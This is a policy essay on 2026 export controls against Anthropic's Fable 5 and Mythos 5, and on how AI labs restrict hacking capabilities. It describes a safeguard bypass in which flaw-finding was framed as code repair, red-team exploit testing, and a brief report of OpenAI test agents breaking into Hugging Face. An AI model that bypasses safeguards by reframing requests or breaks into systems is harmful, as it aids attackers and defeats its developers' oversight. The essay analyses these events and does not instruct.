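Presidents have also set aside the question of foreign availability. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption that people abroad could already get. In 1995 the cryptographer Adam Back printed three lines of encryption code on a T-shirt, with a notice that the shirt was a munition and could not leave the country (Kahn, 2026, *Fix this code*). The following year President Clinton exempted commercial encryption from the foreign availability procedure. He argued in the order that exports could harm national security even where comparable products seemed to be available abroad, and that the government could not discuss the facts publicly without revealing secrets. This reasoning may be right, but outsiders cannot check it. The government dropped most of the controls in 2000.

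### Gaps as evidence of purpose

American courts use a similar comparison to test a law's purpose in free speech cases. Judges call a restriction underinclusive when it leaves alone other things that cause the same harm. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children. California relied on a researcher who had linked the games to aggression, but who had also found similar effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons and games rated suitable for everyone, which the state did not restrict. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that such gaps raise "serious doubts" about whether a government is pursuing its stated aim rather than disfavouring a particular speaker or viewpoint.

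The Court did not find that California's legislators had lied, and it did not need to. A government that restricts speech for its content has to prove that the restriction is necessary, so serious doubt is enough to defeat the restriction. Showing that an official or a company probably acted in bad faith requires more than doubt.

The Court limited the argument four years later in *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015). Florida barred candidates for judge from personally asking for campaign donations, but it let their campaign committees ask and let the candidates write thank-you notes. Lanell Williams-Yulee, who had signed a fundraising letter, argued that these gaps undermined the rule's stated aim of protecting confidence in judges. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a 5–4 majority, accepted that gaps can be revealing but held that a state may deal with the most pressing part of a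 problem first. He reasoned that a candidate's personal request was the part most likely to damage public confidence, and that the rule applied equally to all candidates. A gap is therefore suspicious mainly when the government has no good reason to treat what it restricts as worse than what it allows.

Trade law has a comparable test. In *Australia – Salmon* (1998), the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body examined a ban on uncooked Canadian salmon, which Australia said might carry diseases to its own fish. Australia admitted bait herring and live ornamental fish, although these posed at least as great a risk. WTO members may choose how much protection they want, but they may not make arbitrary distinctions between comparable risks if the result is discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.

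The Appellate Body treated the unjustified difference in treatment as a warning sign of disguised protection. It also found other signs: the difference was large, Australia had no proper risk assessment to support the ban, and it lacked strict controls on moving salmon within the country. A 1995 draft report by Australian officials had recommended admitting some salmon, but the final report a year later reversed this without an adequate explanation. The judges decided that these signs together showed a disguised restriction. This test requires more evidence than a single comparison. It is a test of purpose, but it relies on how the government designed and explained its measure, so the judges did not have to work out what any official privately believed.

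### The Spycatcher ruling

A restriction that was justified when it began can later lose its justification. In 1986 the British government obtained court orders that stopped the *Observer* and the *Guardian* from publishing allegations by Peter Wright, a retired officer of the security service MI5. His memoir, *Spycatcher*, went on sale in the United States in July 1987, and the government did not try to stop people bringing copies into Britain. The House of Lords nevertheless kept the orders in place until October 1988.

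In *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the orders up to the end of July 1987 but held unanimously that they violated press freedom after that. By then the information was no longer secret, and the orders served mainly to protect MI5's reputation and discourage other officers from writing memoirs. The judges thought these aims insufficient. The court's test was whether the restriction was still necessary, which depends largely on its effect. The case also shows that officials may sincerely impose a restriction for one reason and later keep it for another.

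### The directive of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found that Fable 5 would help identify software flaws, despite its safeguards, if they presented the work as ordinary code repair. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it on June 11 during a White House call scheduled to discuss something else.

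At 5:21 the next afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordering it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. News Times (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as customers abroad. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, and switched both models off for everyone.

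Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence. Commerce often sends such letters about sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. But the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds that covered every foreign person. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export.

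Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also pointed out that one of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, while his order applied to foreigners from everywhere. On June 23 an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. These are good reasons to doubt that the order was lawful, but they are little evidence of motive, because officials who sincerely believed they faced an emergency might also have stretched existing law.

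### The claim of wide availability

Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It said the demonstration it had reviewed identified a small number of minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. It named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as one model with the capability shown in the report. Anthropic argued that if the government withdrew models for such narrow failures, nobody could release a new one. It still thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent legal process.

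Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all identified the same flaws. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one of them, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic gave each model the same task, which makes the comparison more relevant than one of general scores. But Anthropic ran it on its own behalf, and the Amazon report remained unpublished.

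Anthropic privately shared the report with Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she described herself as apparently the only outside expert who had read the report. The researchers had used known flaws and flaws they had planted themselves, and had needed several manual steps. Moussouris thought the model had done normal defensive work, and that Anthropic could not prevent it without making the model worse at repairing code.

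Moussouris also drew on her own experience of export controls. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on sensitive exports, restricted "intrusion software" so broadly that the rules covered people reporting flaws and responding to attacks. She was among the experts who spent years negotiating exemptions. That history is good evidence that security controls can hurt defenders without officials intending it.

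On June 14, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. SC Media counted 126 signatures within days, at least 26 of them from current or former heads of corporate security. The signatories argued that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and Kimi could do what had alarmed the White House. They also argued more broadly that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

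The broader claim is much weaker than the narrow one. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, Stamos himself said that only Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack. The spring's exploit tests support this. Zack Korman, co-founder of the security startup Embroidery, complained that statements in the letter contradicted each other. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who also opposed the directive, criticised signatories who had earlier presented Mythos as a threat and now played down its abilities. Several public models could match the bypass whether or not Mythos was unique, so their objections do not affect that evidence.

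### The administration's account

David Sacks, a co-chair of the President's science and technology advisory council and formerly the administration's AI czar, defended the order on June 13. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his account that officials asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that the administration acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. Sacks said a bypass that let people use a cyberweapon could not be minor. He accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety after lobbying the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. He also denied that the order was connected to the company's earlier disputes with the government, and said the administration wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had fixed the problem.

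The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic refused to resolve the issue. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said that Anthropic at first would not do anything because it did not consider the issue real. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused. Both accounts could be partly true. Sacks said officials had asked for two things, one of which was withdrawing the model, and Anthropic's public statement shows that it saw no reason to do that.

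Officials may also have been concerned about suspected unauthorised access from China, which *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) lists among the reported reasons for the order. Semafor reported that the White House suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy or distill it. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the bypass. If the suspicion was a real reason for the order, it explains why the order covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, and the comparison with GPT-5.5 does not address it.

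Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, gave Congress a third explanation in July. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He said the evaluation was done elsewhere in the Commerce Department and mentioned CAISI, its AI testing centre. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to. The government has not published an assessment that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's tests.

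### The lifting of the controls

Commerce restored access in two stages. On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he cited significant progress in the talks and appropriate safeguards against diversion, meaning the model reaching someone who should not have it. The more dangerous configuration came back while Fable 5 remained unavailable, which makes sense if officials trusted vetting more than filters.

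On June 30, Lutnick lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and address security problems, contribute to standards for later models, and tell officials when it found malicious use. In a more detailed description of its commitments, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for government research. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), which could mean almost anything.

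Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. The company said the classifier stopped the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but interrupted harmless coding work more often. So if Moussouris meant that Anthropic could not block the technique, she was wrong, but she was right that blocking it would hurt defenders.

The repair probably did little to keep the demonstrated capability from attackers. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic had found that this model could identify the same flaws. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, but attackers could also use Kimi. The new classifier might still have been worthwhile if it made a more serious bypass harder to find.

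### Whether Anthropic contradicted itself

In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its exceptional hacking ability. In June, it objected to a government restriction, arguing that other models had the same capability. Anthropic appeared to be using the availability test against the government after critics had used it against Anthropic.

In April, Anthropic described what its model could do for someone with unrestricted access, especially in building attacks, whereas in June it described what Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable 5 with its safeguards on. On June 30 it said that Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, and that Fable 5, because of its safeguards, offered attackers no such unique ability. It did not say that GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos. The claim that Mythos-class models were not unique came from the open letter, and critics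 who attribute it to Anthropic are mistaken.

The company's earlier conduct also fits this distinction. It withheld Mythos Preview partly because it did not yet have adequate safeguards. By June it had doubled the staff working on them, and outside testers had helped examine them for thousands of hours in total. Withholding a dangerous model in April is consistent with selling a version with safeguards two months later, provided the safeguards work.

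That condition is also the best argument against Anthropic. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so only the safeguards keep customers from using the abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. A bypass can therefore matter even if its first results are harmless, because it may be a sign that someone will find a worse one. GPT-5.5 could produce the same results, but a complete failure of its safeguards would have given attackers a less capable model.

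Suppose, with invented numbers, that Fable 5's safeguards have a 1 percent chance of failing completely, and that such a failure would cause $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million. A weaker model with a 10 percent chance of a failure that would cause $1 billion of harm has the same expected harm. Anthropic could therefore call Mythos uniquely dangerous and still say that Fable's risks were comparable to those of models already on sale. But if Amazon's report raised the chance of a complete failure from 1 to 3 percent, Fable's expected harm would rise to $300 million, even though every result in the report was available elsewhere.

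How much the report should have raised that chance depends on how the safeguards work. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, as what it calls a safety margin around the dangerous ones. By its account, the Amazon researchers bypassed only this margin. When it released Fable 5, Anthropic had said it expected some bypasses, and nobody had reported a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. On that evidence, a minor bypass three days after the release was not very surprising and should have raised the chance only a little. Amodei's critics can answer that most of the evidence about the safeguards came from the company that wanted to sell the model.

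Anthropic's safety margin blocked work that Kimi and Haiku would do, and the company accepted complaints from paying customers as a result. The most likely reason is that it could not draw an exact line between harmless and dangerous requests. This is a safety reason for restricting something available elsewhere, which is awkward for Anthropic's critics. It is also awkward for Anthropic, because officials could give a similar reason for their own caution. Anthropic therefore could not argue that restricting a capability is always pointless when it is available elsewhere.

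Anthropic did not contradict itself about what its models could do. Its comparison answered the charge that Fable 5 had given attackers something new, but only partly answered the worry that the barrier might fail again. The company's statements about finding flaws are still in tension, because it listed this among the dangers in April and described it as routine defensive work in June. Most of that tension is explained by the fact that obscure flaws in well-tested software are harder to find than the simple ones in Amazon's report.

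### The legal tests applied to the directive

GPT-5.5 would not count in a foreign availability claim, because OpenAI is an American company. Kimi K2.7 would be much better evidence, since China produces it and anyone can copy it. Kimi would probably satisfy all the criteria if the order had controlled only the behaviour in Amazon's report, but it controlled two entire models. The claim would probably fail for Mythos 5, because in June 2026 no foreign model was known to match it at building exploits. The new GLM-5.2 was still far behind even Mythos Preview. For Fable 5, the answer would depend on whether officials considered the abilities its safeguards allowed or those of the underlying model.

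The procedure would also have been too slow, since the controls lasted only 18 days. A technical advisory committee, a group of experts that advises Commerce, can certify foreign availability and get a decision within 90 days. Moussouris serves on one. A finding of foreign availability would have shown that the control was ineffective, but not that officials had known this or had some other aim.

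One of the laws Lutnick cited, as reproduced by FindLaw, also requires officials to consider a technology's development abroad and how well controls would limit its spread before they identify it for control. They must also invite public comment. The same law allows interim controls, which is how Commerce could claim to act at once. Skipping the comparison with technology abroad for a few days in an emergency is understandable, but it would be harder to excuse in a lasting restriction.

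The reasoning in *Brown* gives more support to people who suspected retaliation. The government restricted Fable 5 over a capability that GPT-5.5 and several other models also had, but left those models on sale. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that this was leading some people to connect the order with the Pentagon's February decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Brown* might not apply in court, because whether a model's answers count as speech is unsettled, but its reasoning about purpose fits the case well.

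Officials could cite *Williams-Yulee* in reply. They had just learned of a bypass in a product built on the country's most capable hacking model, and it was reasonable to deal with that before weaker models. This explains why they did not restrict the weaker models if they were worried about the bypassed barrier, but not if they were worried about the particular flaws it had let through. Florida's rule also applied to every candidate, while Lutnick's letter named one company. DW also reported that two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which weakens the suspicion that it was interested only in Anthropic. But it still treated the two companies differently, asking OpenAI before a release and ordering Anthropic to act after one.

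Several of the warning signs from *Australia – Salmon* were present too. Commerce treated similar behaviour differently and published no risk assessment. It also abruptly changed course, having said in May 2025 that it would rescind the previous administration's AI export rule because such rules stifled innovation. However, the tribunal was looking for disguised protection of a domestic industry, which fits the directive poorly. The order hurt an American company and its American customers while Chinese models stayed available. OpenAI may have gained some business, but the warning came from Amazon, which had billions invested in Anthropic. The signs are therefore better evidence of poor procedure, or of some undisclosed political purpose, than of protectionism.

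The *Spycatcher* ruling counts most strongly against restricting the particular results in Amazon's report, because most of the flaws were already public. It gives little reason to lift the restriction on Mythos 5. Even if a Chinese group had gained access to the model, that would not have made it generally available in the way that American publication made Wright's memoir available. The ruling is also a reason to look at what a restriction achieves besides its stated aim. Kessler told Congress that AI companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate with the voluntary testing process that the President had set up in June. The episode gave officials influence over future releases, but a government that cared only about safety would also have wanted that influence.

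None of these rules can establish why Lutnick signed the letter. The best evidence for retaliation is the hostility between the administration and Anthropic. Kahn relays an Axios report in which an unnamed source said the administration viewed Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and suggested that Anthropic's choice of her as a reviewer had inflamed the dispute. People interested only in the bypass would not have cared about her politics.

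The evidence against a punitive motive is somewhat stronger. The bypass was real, and a company with a financial stake in Anthropic's success had reported it. Sacks said publicly that the administration wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic fixed the problem, and Lutnick lifted them 17 days later. The published conditions concern security testing and information sharing, not the military uses that had caused the dispute with the Pentagon. A government that wanted to punish Anthropic would probably have asked for more or waited longer. The most likely explanation is that officials were sincerely alarmed, knew little about what other models could do, and distrusted Anthropic when it tried to tell them. Commerce could still test that explanation by publishing the evaluation Kessler described, with its date and any comparison it made with GPT-5.5 and Kimi.

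## What restrictors do once others have caught up

Anthropic could have withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026 for safety, for advantage or for both, and the decision would have looked the same from outside. A company's later decisions should reveal more about its motive. Once it knows that a rival has the same capability, it can no longer claim to be honestly mistaken about its lead, and it has to keep deciding whether to maintain, narrow or drop the limit. The table shows which decisions to expect under each motive. It also covers outside pressure, since a law, a government request or a hardware shortage can leave a company little choice.

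| Once the capability is matched | Safety motive | Advantage motive | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the restrictor relax the limit? | Yes, for the matched part, unless its model would still be an easier source for attackers | Yes if the limit loses customers, no if it still brings publicity or protects a product | When the pressure ends, whatever rivals offer |
| Does the limit cover only the dangerous skill? | Mostly, with a margin for error | Often wider, reaching work that helps competitors | As wide as the authority wants |
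| Does it admit competitors and critics? | Yes, if they defend important systems or can test its claims | It prefers paying customers and keeps rivals out | It admits whomever the authority approves |
| Does it bear a cost? | Yes, up to the value of the harm it expects to prevent | Only if it expects to earn more later | Yes, because refusing would cost more |
| Did it say beforehand what would end the limit? | Probably, so that others can check and plan | Probably not, because it wants to keep its options open | Often it can't, because somebody else decides |

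Whether a company drops the limit reveals the least about its motive, though critics usually look at this. A company that wants to reduce harm drops a limit that no longer prevents any, and so does a company that wants revenue, because the limit sends customers to a rival. The revenue a limit costs the company is better evidence, because a company can't fake the loss of a sale. The limit's scope is also better evidence, since safety doesn't explain a limit on harmless work that would help competitors.

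Several signs of a safety motive may be weaker evidence than they seem if they share a source. Suppose an observer starts with odds of 2 to 1 in favour of a safety motive over an advantage motive, then sees a narrow limit, access for rivals and a stated end point, each twice as likely under a safety motive. If the signs are independent, the odds rise to 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 to 1. But if the company's press office recommended all three as a package, they count as one piece of evidence, and the odds rise only to 4 to 1.

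### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and published only the smallest of its four versions. That week, the machine-learning teacher Jeremy Howard reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that academic language researchers had reacted largely negatively. Some used an early form of the availability test, arguing that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI could only be withholding it to attract media attention.

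OpenAI then released the larger versions in stages. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of them on a scale up to 10.

| Release | Parameters | Credibility score |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Others caught up before the last stage of GPT-2's release. In August, OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, although none had published a model of the largest size. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington were also withholding their own large models. Soon afterwards, four researchers at Brown University built a 1.5-billion-parameter copy and put it online for anyone to download. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues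 pointed out that OpenAI's strategy depended on such models being difficult to replicate. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

When OpenAI released the full model in November, it acknowledged that larger language models had come out since August, but said it had kept to its original plan so that the field would have a complete example of a staged release. By its own account, those models did not end the restriction. It gave other reasons for the release: it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, publishing the model would help people detect its output, and the full version's writing was only slightly more credible than the writing of the version already available.

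The credibility scores show an early example of the ratchet problem. The last step added only 0.19 points, but the two steps since May together added 0.84. OpenAI also released the full model without a protection it had considered important. In August it had said that a practical detector of machine-written text would probably need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate. The detector it published in November caught about 95 percent of the full model's output, and OpenAI said this was not good enough to rely on alone.

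Judged by the table, OpenAI did fairly well. It let four research institutions study the full model before release. In August it said it planned to publish the model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change this. It then gave the model away, which is only weak evidence against a wish for lasting exclusivity, because a model that people can already copy is worth little to its owner. OpenAI also gave up little revenue by restricting GPT-2, which was not a commercial product. These facts fit both a safety motive and a wish to set an example for other developers. A wish for publicity could have influenced the February announcement, but it does not explain why OpenAI spent nine months on partnerships and detection research.

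An outsider with no product to protect also restricted a capability that was already available. The essay *Addendum* explains why its writer, who had tried to copy the full GPT-2, did not publish the result. The writer thought the copy was less dangerous at generating text than even the smallest version OpenAI had released, but worried that someone might use it as a shortcut to a stronger model and that releasing it would "undermine my overall message". The availability test would have wrongly treated this decision as evidence of a commercial motive.

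### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2

The newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares Anthropic's April announcement with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 and finds elements of a publicity stunt in both. It points out that as long as Anthropic's model outperformed its competitors', Anthropic had little to lose by creating a buzz while it prepared a commercial release. Anthropic's later conduct, when it had more to lose by waiting, is therefore better evidence of its motives.

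The April limit covered the whole model, including abilities unrelated to hacking. In June Anthropic replaced it with a narrower one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced that Fable 5 was on general sale, with safeguards that would intervene in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Mythos 5 went to Glasswing members, and Anthropic promised a broader trusted-access programme "soon". Both configurations cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60 percent less than Mythos Preview. A company trying to profit from exclusivity would probably have kept the price up, unless the new model was much cheaper to run.

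Anthropic narrowed its restriction in June, when no open-weight model matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, so competition from free models had not yet forced the change. In April it had said it wanted better safeguards before releasing a model of this class widely, and it narrowed the restriction after saying it had them. It had therefore set its condition in advance, although only Anthropic could judge when that condition was met. A company that wanted to start selling before its rivals caught up might also have chosen the same month.

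Anthropic next eased its hacking safeguards on September 1, a week after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's parameters. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, reports that the new Fable 5.1 let ordinary customers look for vulnerabilities in source code. It still sent requests for exploits, penetration testing (authorised attacks that check a system's defences) and analysis of compiled programs to Opus 4.8. A company applying the availability test in good faith would have drawn the line in almost the same place, because GLM-5.3 had tied with Mythos 5 at detecting flaws but was well behind it at building exploits.

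The match may be a coincidence, however. According to paddo, Anthropic presented the change as a way to block fewer harmless requests, which it had promised in June to do as quickly as it could. A week was also very little time to respond to GLM-5.3, even allowing for Z.ai's announcement in mid-August. The best evidence that Anthropic wasn't responding to GLM-5.3 comes from biology. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in early August the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 percent, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. A Chinese model's hacking skills would not explain that change. Anthropic seems to have been making its safeguards more precise in several fields at once, which pleases customers and reduces safety very little if the filters have improved.

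Later in September, Anthropic's staff found that GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. The company still did not open exploit work to everyone. It widened vetted access in October, and when it announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, it kept the division between a guarded public model and a less restricted one that security and biomedical organisations can apply to use. Critics can fairly say that some of what Fable 5.2 refuses is now free elsewhere. But Anthropic was no longer restricting Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5 was considerably better at exploits than GLM-5.3. A filter also can't easily allow attacks up to GLM-5.3's level while blocking more difficult ones, because the requests look much the same.

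The safeguards did reduce Fable's performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long technical tasks such as physics simulation and formal proofs, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8, although they are the same model. None of the tasks was about hacking. Anthropic published both scores and attributed the gap to tasks where an earlier, less precise version of its hacking safeguards had intervened. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance could account for some of the difference. Even so, Anthropic is accepting a real commercial cost by showing customers that its safeguards make a product it sells worse.

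The limit on exploits also had a practical effect. According to paddo, the security firm Trajectory Labs sent Fable 5.1 about 6,500 requests over 74 hours, and the model never produced a working exploit by itself. The testers obtained four exploits only by bringing in a second, weaker model.

Anthropic's choice of who benefits from the unrestricted model is harder to interpret. All its enterprise customers can use Claude Security, a tool that searches their code for flaws and runs on Mythos 5.1. They see what the model finds but can't give it their own instructions. This is a sensible way to help defenders without helping attackers, but it also fits Ben Thompson's prediction that Anthropic would move its best models' abilities into its own products. Meanwhile, independent security teams waited until October for the broader access that Anthropic had promised "soon" in June and "in the near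 future" in September. The three weeks that Fable and Mythos were offline in June explain only part of that delay.

Safety and revenue both remain plausible motives for the whole sequence, and Anthropic probably had both. Publicity alone does not explain why it kept safeguards that annoyed paying customers long after the April headlines. A wish to keep the model exclusive doesn't fit well with the lower price and steadily wider access. A lack of hardware can't have been the main reason after June, when the same underlying model went on general sale. Anthropic could narrow the possibilities further by stating how capable a freely available model would have to be before Anthropic let ordinary customers build exploits.

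### OpenAI's restricted cyber models

OpenAI restricted its own hacking models in several ways in 2026. In April it offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted defenders, and soon afterwards it sold GPT-5.5 to everyone, with safeguards. The government then asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to approved customers. In late summer OpenAI limited the release of Astra, citing the model's hacking ability. By August, organisations had to register with OpenAI to build exploits with its most capable models, and Anthropic also required registration.

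By then, the two companies' best models were almost equal. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports ExploitBench scores of 78.0 percent for Mythos 5 and 76.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each company could therefore have argued that its own limits prevented little because the other had the same capability. Neither company made that argument, and attackers could not easily get either model. The two could be developers who restrained themselves because each expected the other to, or sellers who did not want to undercut each other. The facts do not show which explanation is right.

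The Chinese model GLM-5.3 gave OpenAI a possible reason to loosen its limits, under the competitor clause in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, instead linked to the model's launch page in an August 17 post and warned that open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the best available would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

Brockman had reason to take the danger seriously, because OpenAI's own test agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier. But issuing a warning required no sacrifice, and this one was about a competing product that would soon be free. Outsiders would have learned more about OpenAI's motives if he had also explained which of its restrictions still made sense after GLM-5.3's release and which did not.

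Safety, advantage and government pressure could each explain OpenAI's conduct, more so than Anthropic's. The request from officials is enough to explain the early limits on GPT-5.6, so we can learn little from them about what OpenAI would have done on its own. The restriction on Astra is better evidence of a safety motive, because OpenAI held back a leading product while Anthropic was advertising fewer interruptions. But OpenAI may also have been protecting itself after the embarrassing break-in.

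### Z.ai's delay

A developer that gives its models away has less exclusivity to protect, so its restrictions might seem clearer evidence of a safety motive. On August 14, for example, Z.ai announced a two-week safety delay in releasing GLM-5.3's parameters. eWeek quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI governance organisation, as saying that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

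Z.ai had partly created the danger it was responding to. Axios reports that the company deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. The model's ability to build exploits then grew more than the company had intended. Training a model to find flaws is reasonable for a company that wants to help defenders, and Z.ai supported that aim by keeping a public record of 2,436 flaws its models had found in 269 open-source projects and offering maintainers free scans of their code. Both efforts took resources and helped people who were not its customers.

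Z.ai lost very little by delaying the release of GLM-5.3's parameters. It was already selling access to the model through its own service, with subscriptions from $18 a month, and no other company could host the model until the parameters were published, so a short wait brought in some exclusive sales. The wait was also shorter than planned, as noze found that Z.ai uploaded the files on August 25, after 11 days. Moonshot had scheduled the same gap between announcing Kimi K3 and releasing its parameters. Z.ai's security partners may have used the time well, but a delay of that length is not in itself a sign of unusual caution.

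The delay was also too short to give defenders much of a head start, since maintainers needed about two weeks to patch a single serious flaw. During the delay, Z.ai had limited the exploit features to vetted partners. It could no longer do so after August 25, and it acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people used or modified the model.

GLM-5.3's licence contains a stranger restriction. According to noze, a company that sells access to the model must first pass a Z.ai security review if it and its affiliates have annual revenue above $10 billion. Z.ai decides what the review covers. Everyone else can use, modify and sell the model freely, and the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash has no such condition.

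The clause has the kind of gap that made the Supreme Court doubt California's reasons in *Brown*. It applies to the giant cloud companies, which are better placed than most hosts to detect criminals among their customers, and exempts small hosts that may not check anyone. The companies it covers are also the ones that could take the most business from Z.ai. A large host could spread the model to more people, so a safety reason is possible, but a wish for bargaining power explains the $10 billion threshold better. A company that gives a model away can still have commercial reasons to restrict it. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Kimi K3 also came with a restrictive licence.

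Z.ai may also have been thinking about regulators. On July 8, Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts thought Beijing might soon change its approach to open-weight models. The Trump administration also appeared to be considering rules for them. This gave Z.ai good reason to show that it could be careful without being forced. As with Mythos, announcing that the model was too capable to publish immediately was also excellent advertising. The delay is consistent with concern for safety, a desire for publicity and a wish to forestall regulation, while the licence clause looks more like an attempt to gain an advantage.

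### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

Moonshot restricted the capability itself. It introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October and promised to publish the parameters by November 4. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives the fullest account of how it restricted the model. Moonshot had noticed that its models became better at finding and exploiting flaws with more post-training. It traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

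The company then measured the difference with an in-house test, which used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and kept the usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run code of its choosing. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the version for release solved 81.0 percent.

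The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but left it far more capable than its predecessor. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent. The new model gained 47.7 percentage points over K3 instead of the 57.2 it would have gained without the removal, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. These are Moonshot's own figures, on a test that outsiders can't run.

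Constantin adds that Moonshot reports a score of 85.7 percent for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model. So the unfiltered version would have scored higher than DeepSeek's model, and the filtered one scores slightly lower. If the scores are right, Moonshot avoided setting a new record for freely available hacking ability, but an attacker who wants more than K3.1 Pro offers can download DeepSeek's model instead. By the availability test, roughly half of the 9.5 points Moonshot removed were already available elsewhere.

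Of the companies, Moonshot came closest to stating a general rule in advance. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes its aim of not releasing open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier explains that the company justified the release by saying that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot was therefore using the availability test to decide what to release, and outsiders could in principle check each decision against that test.

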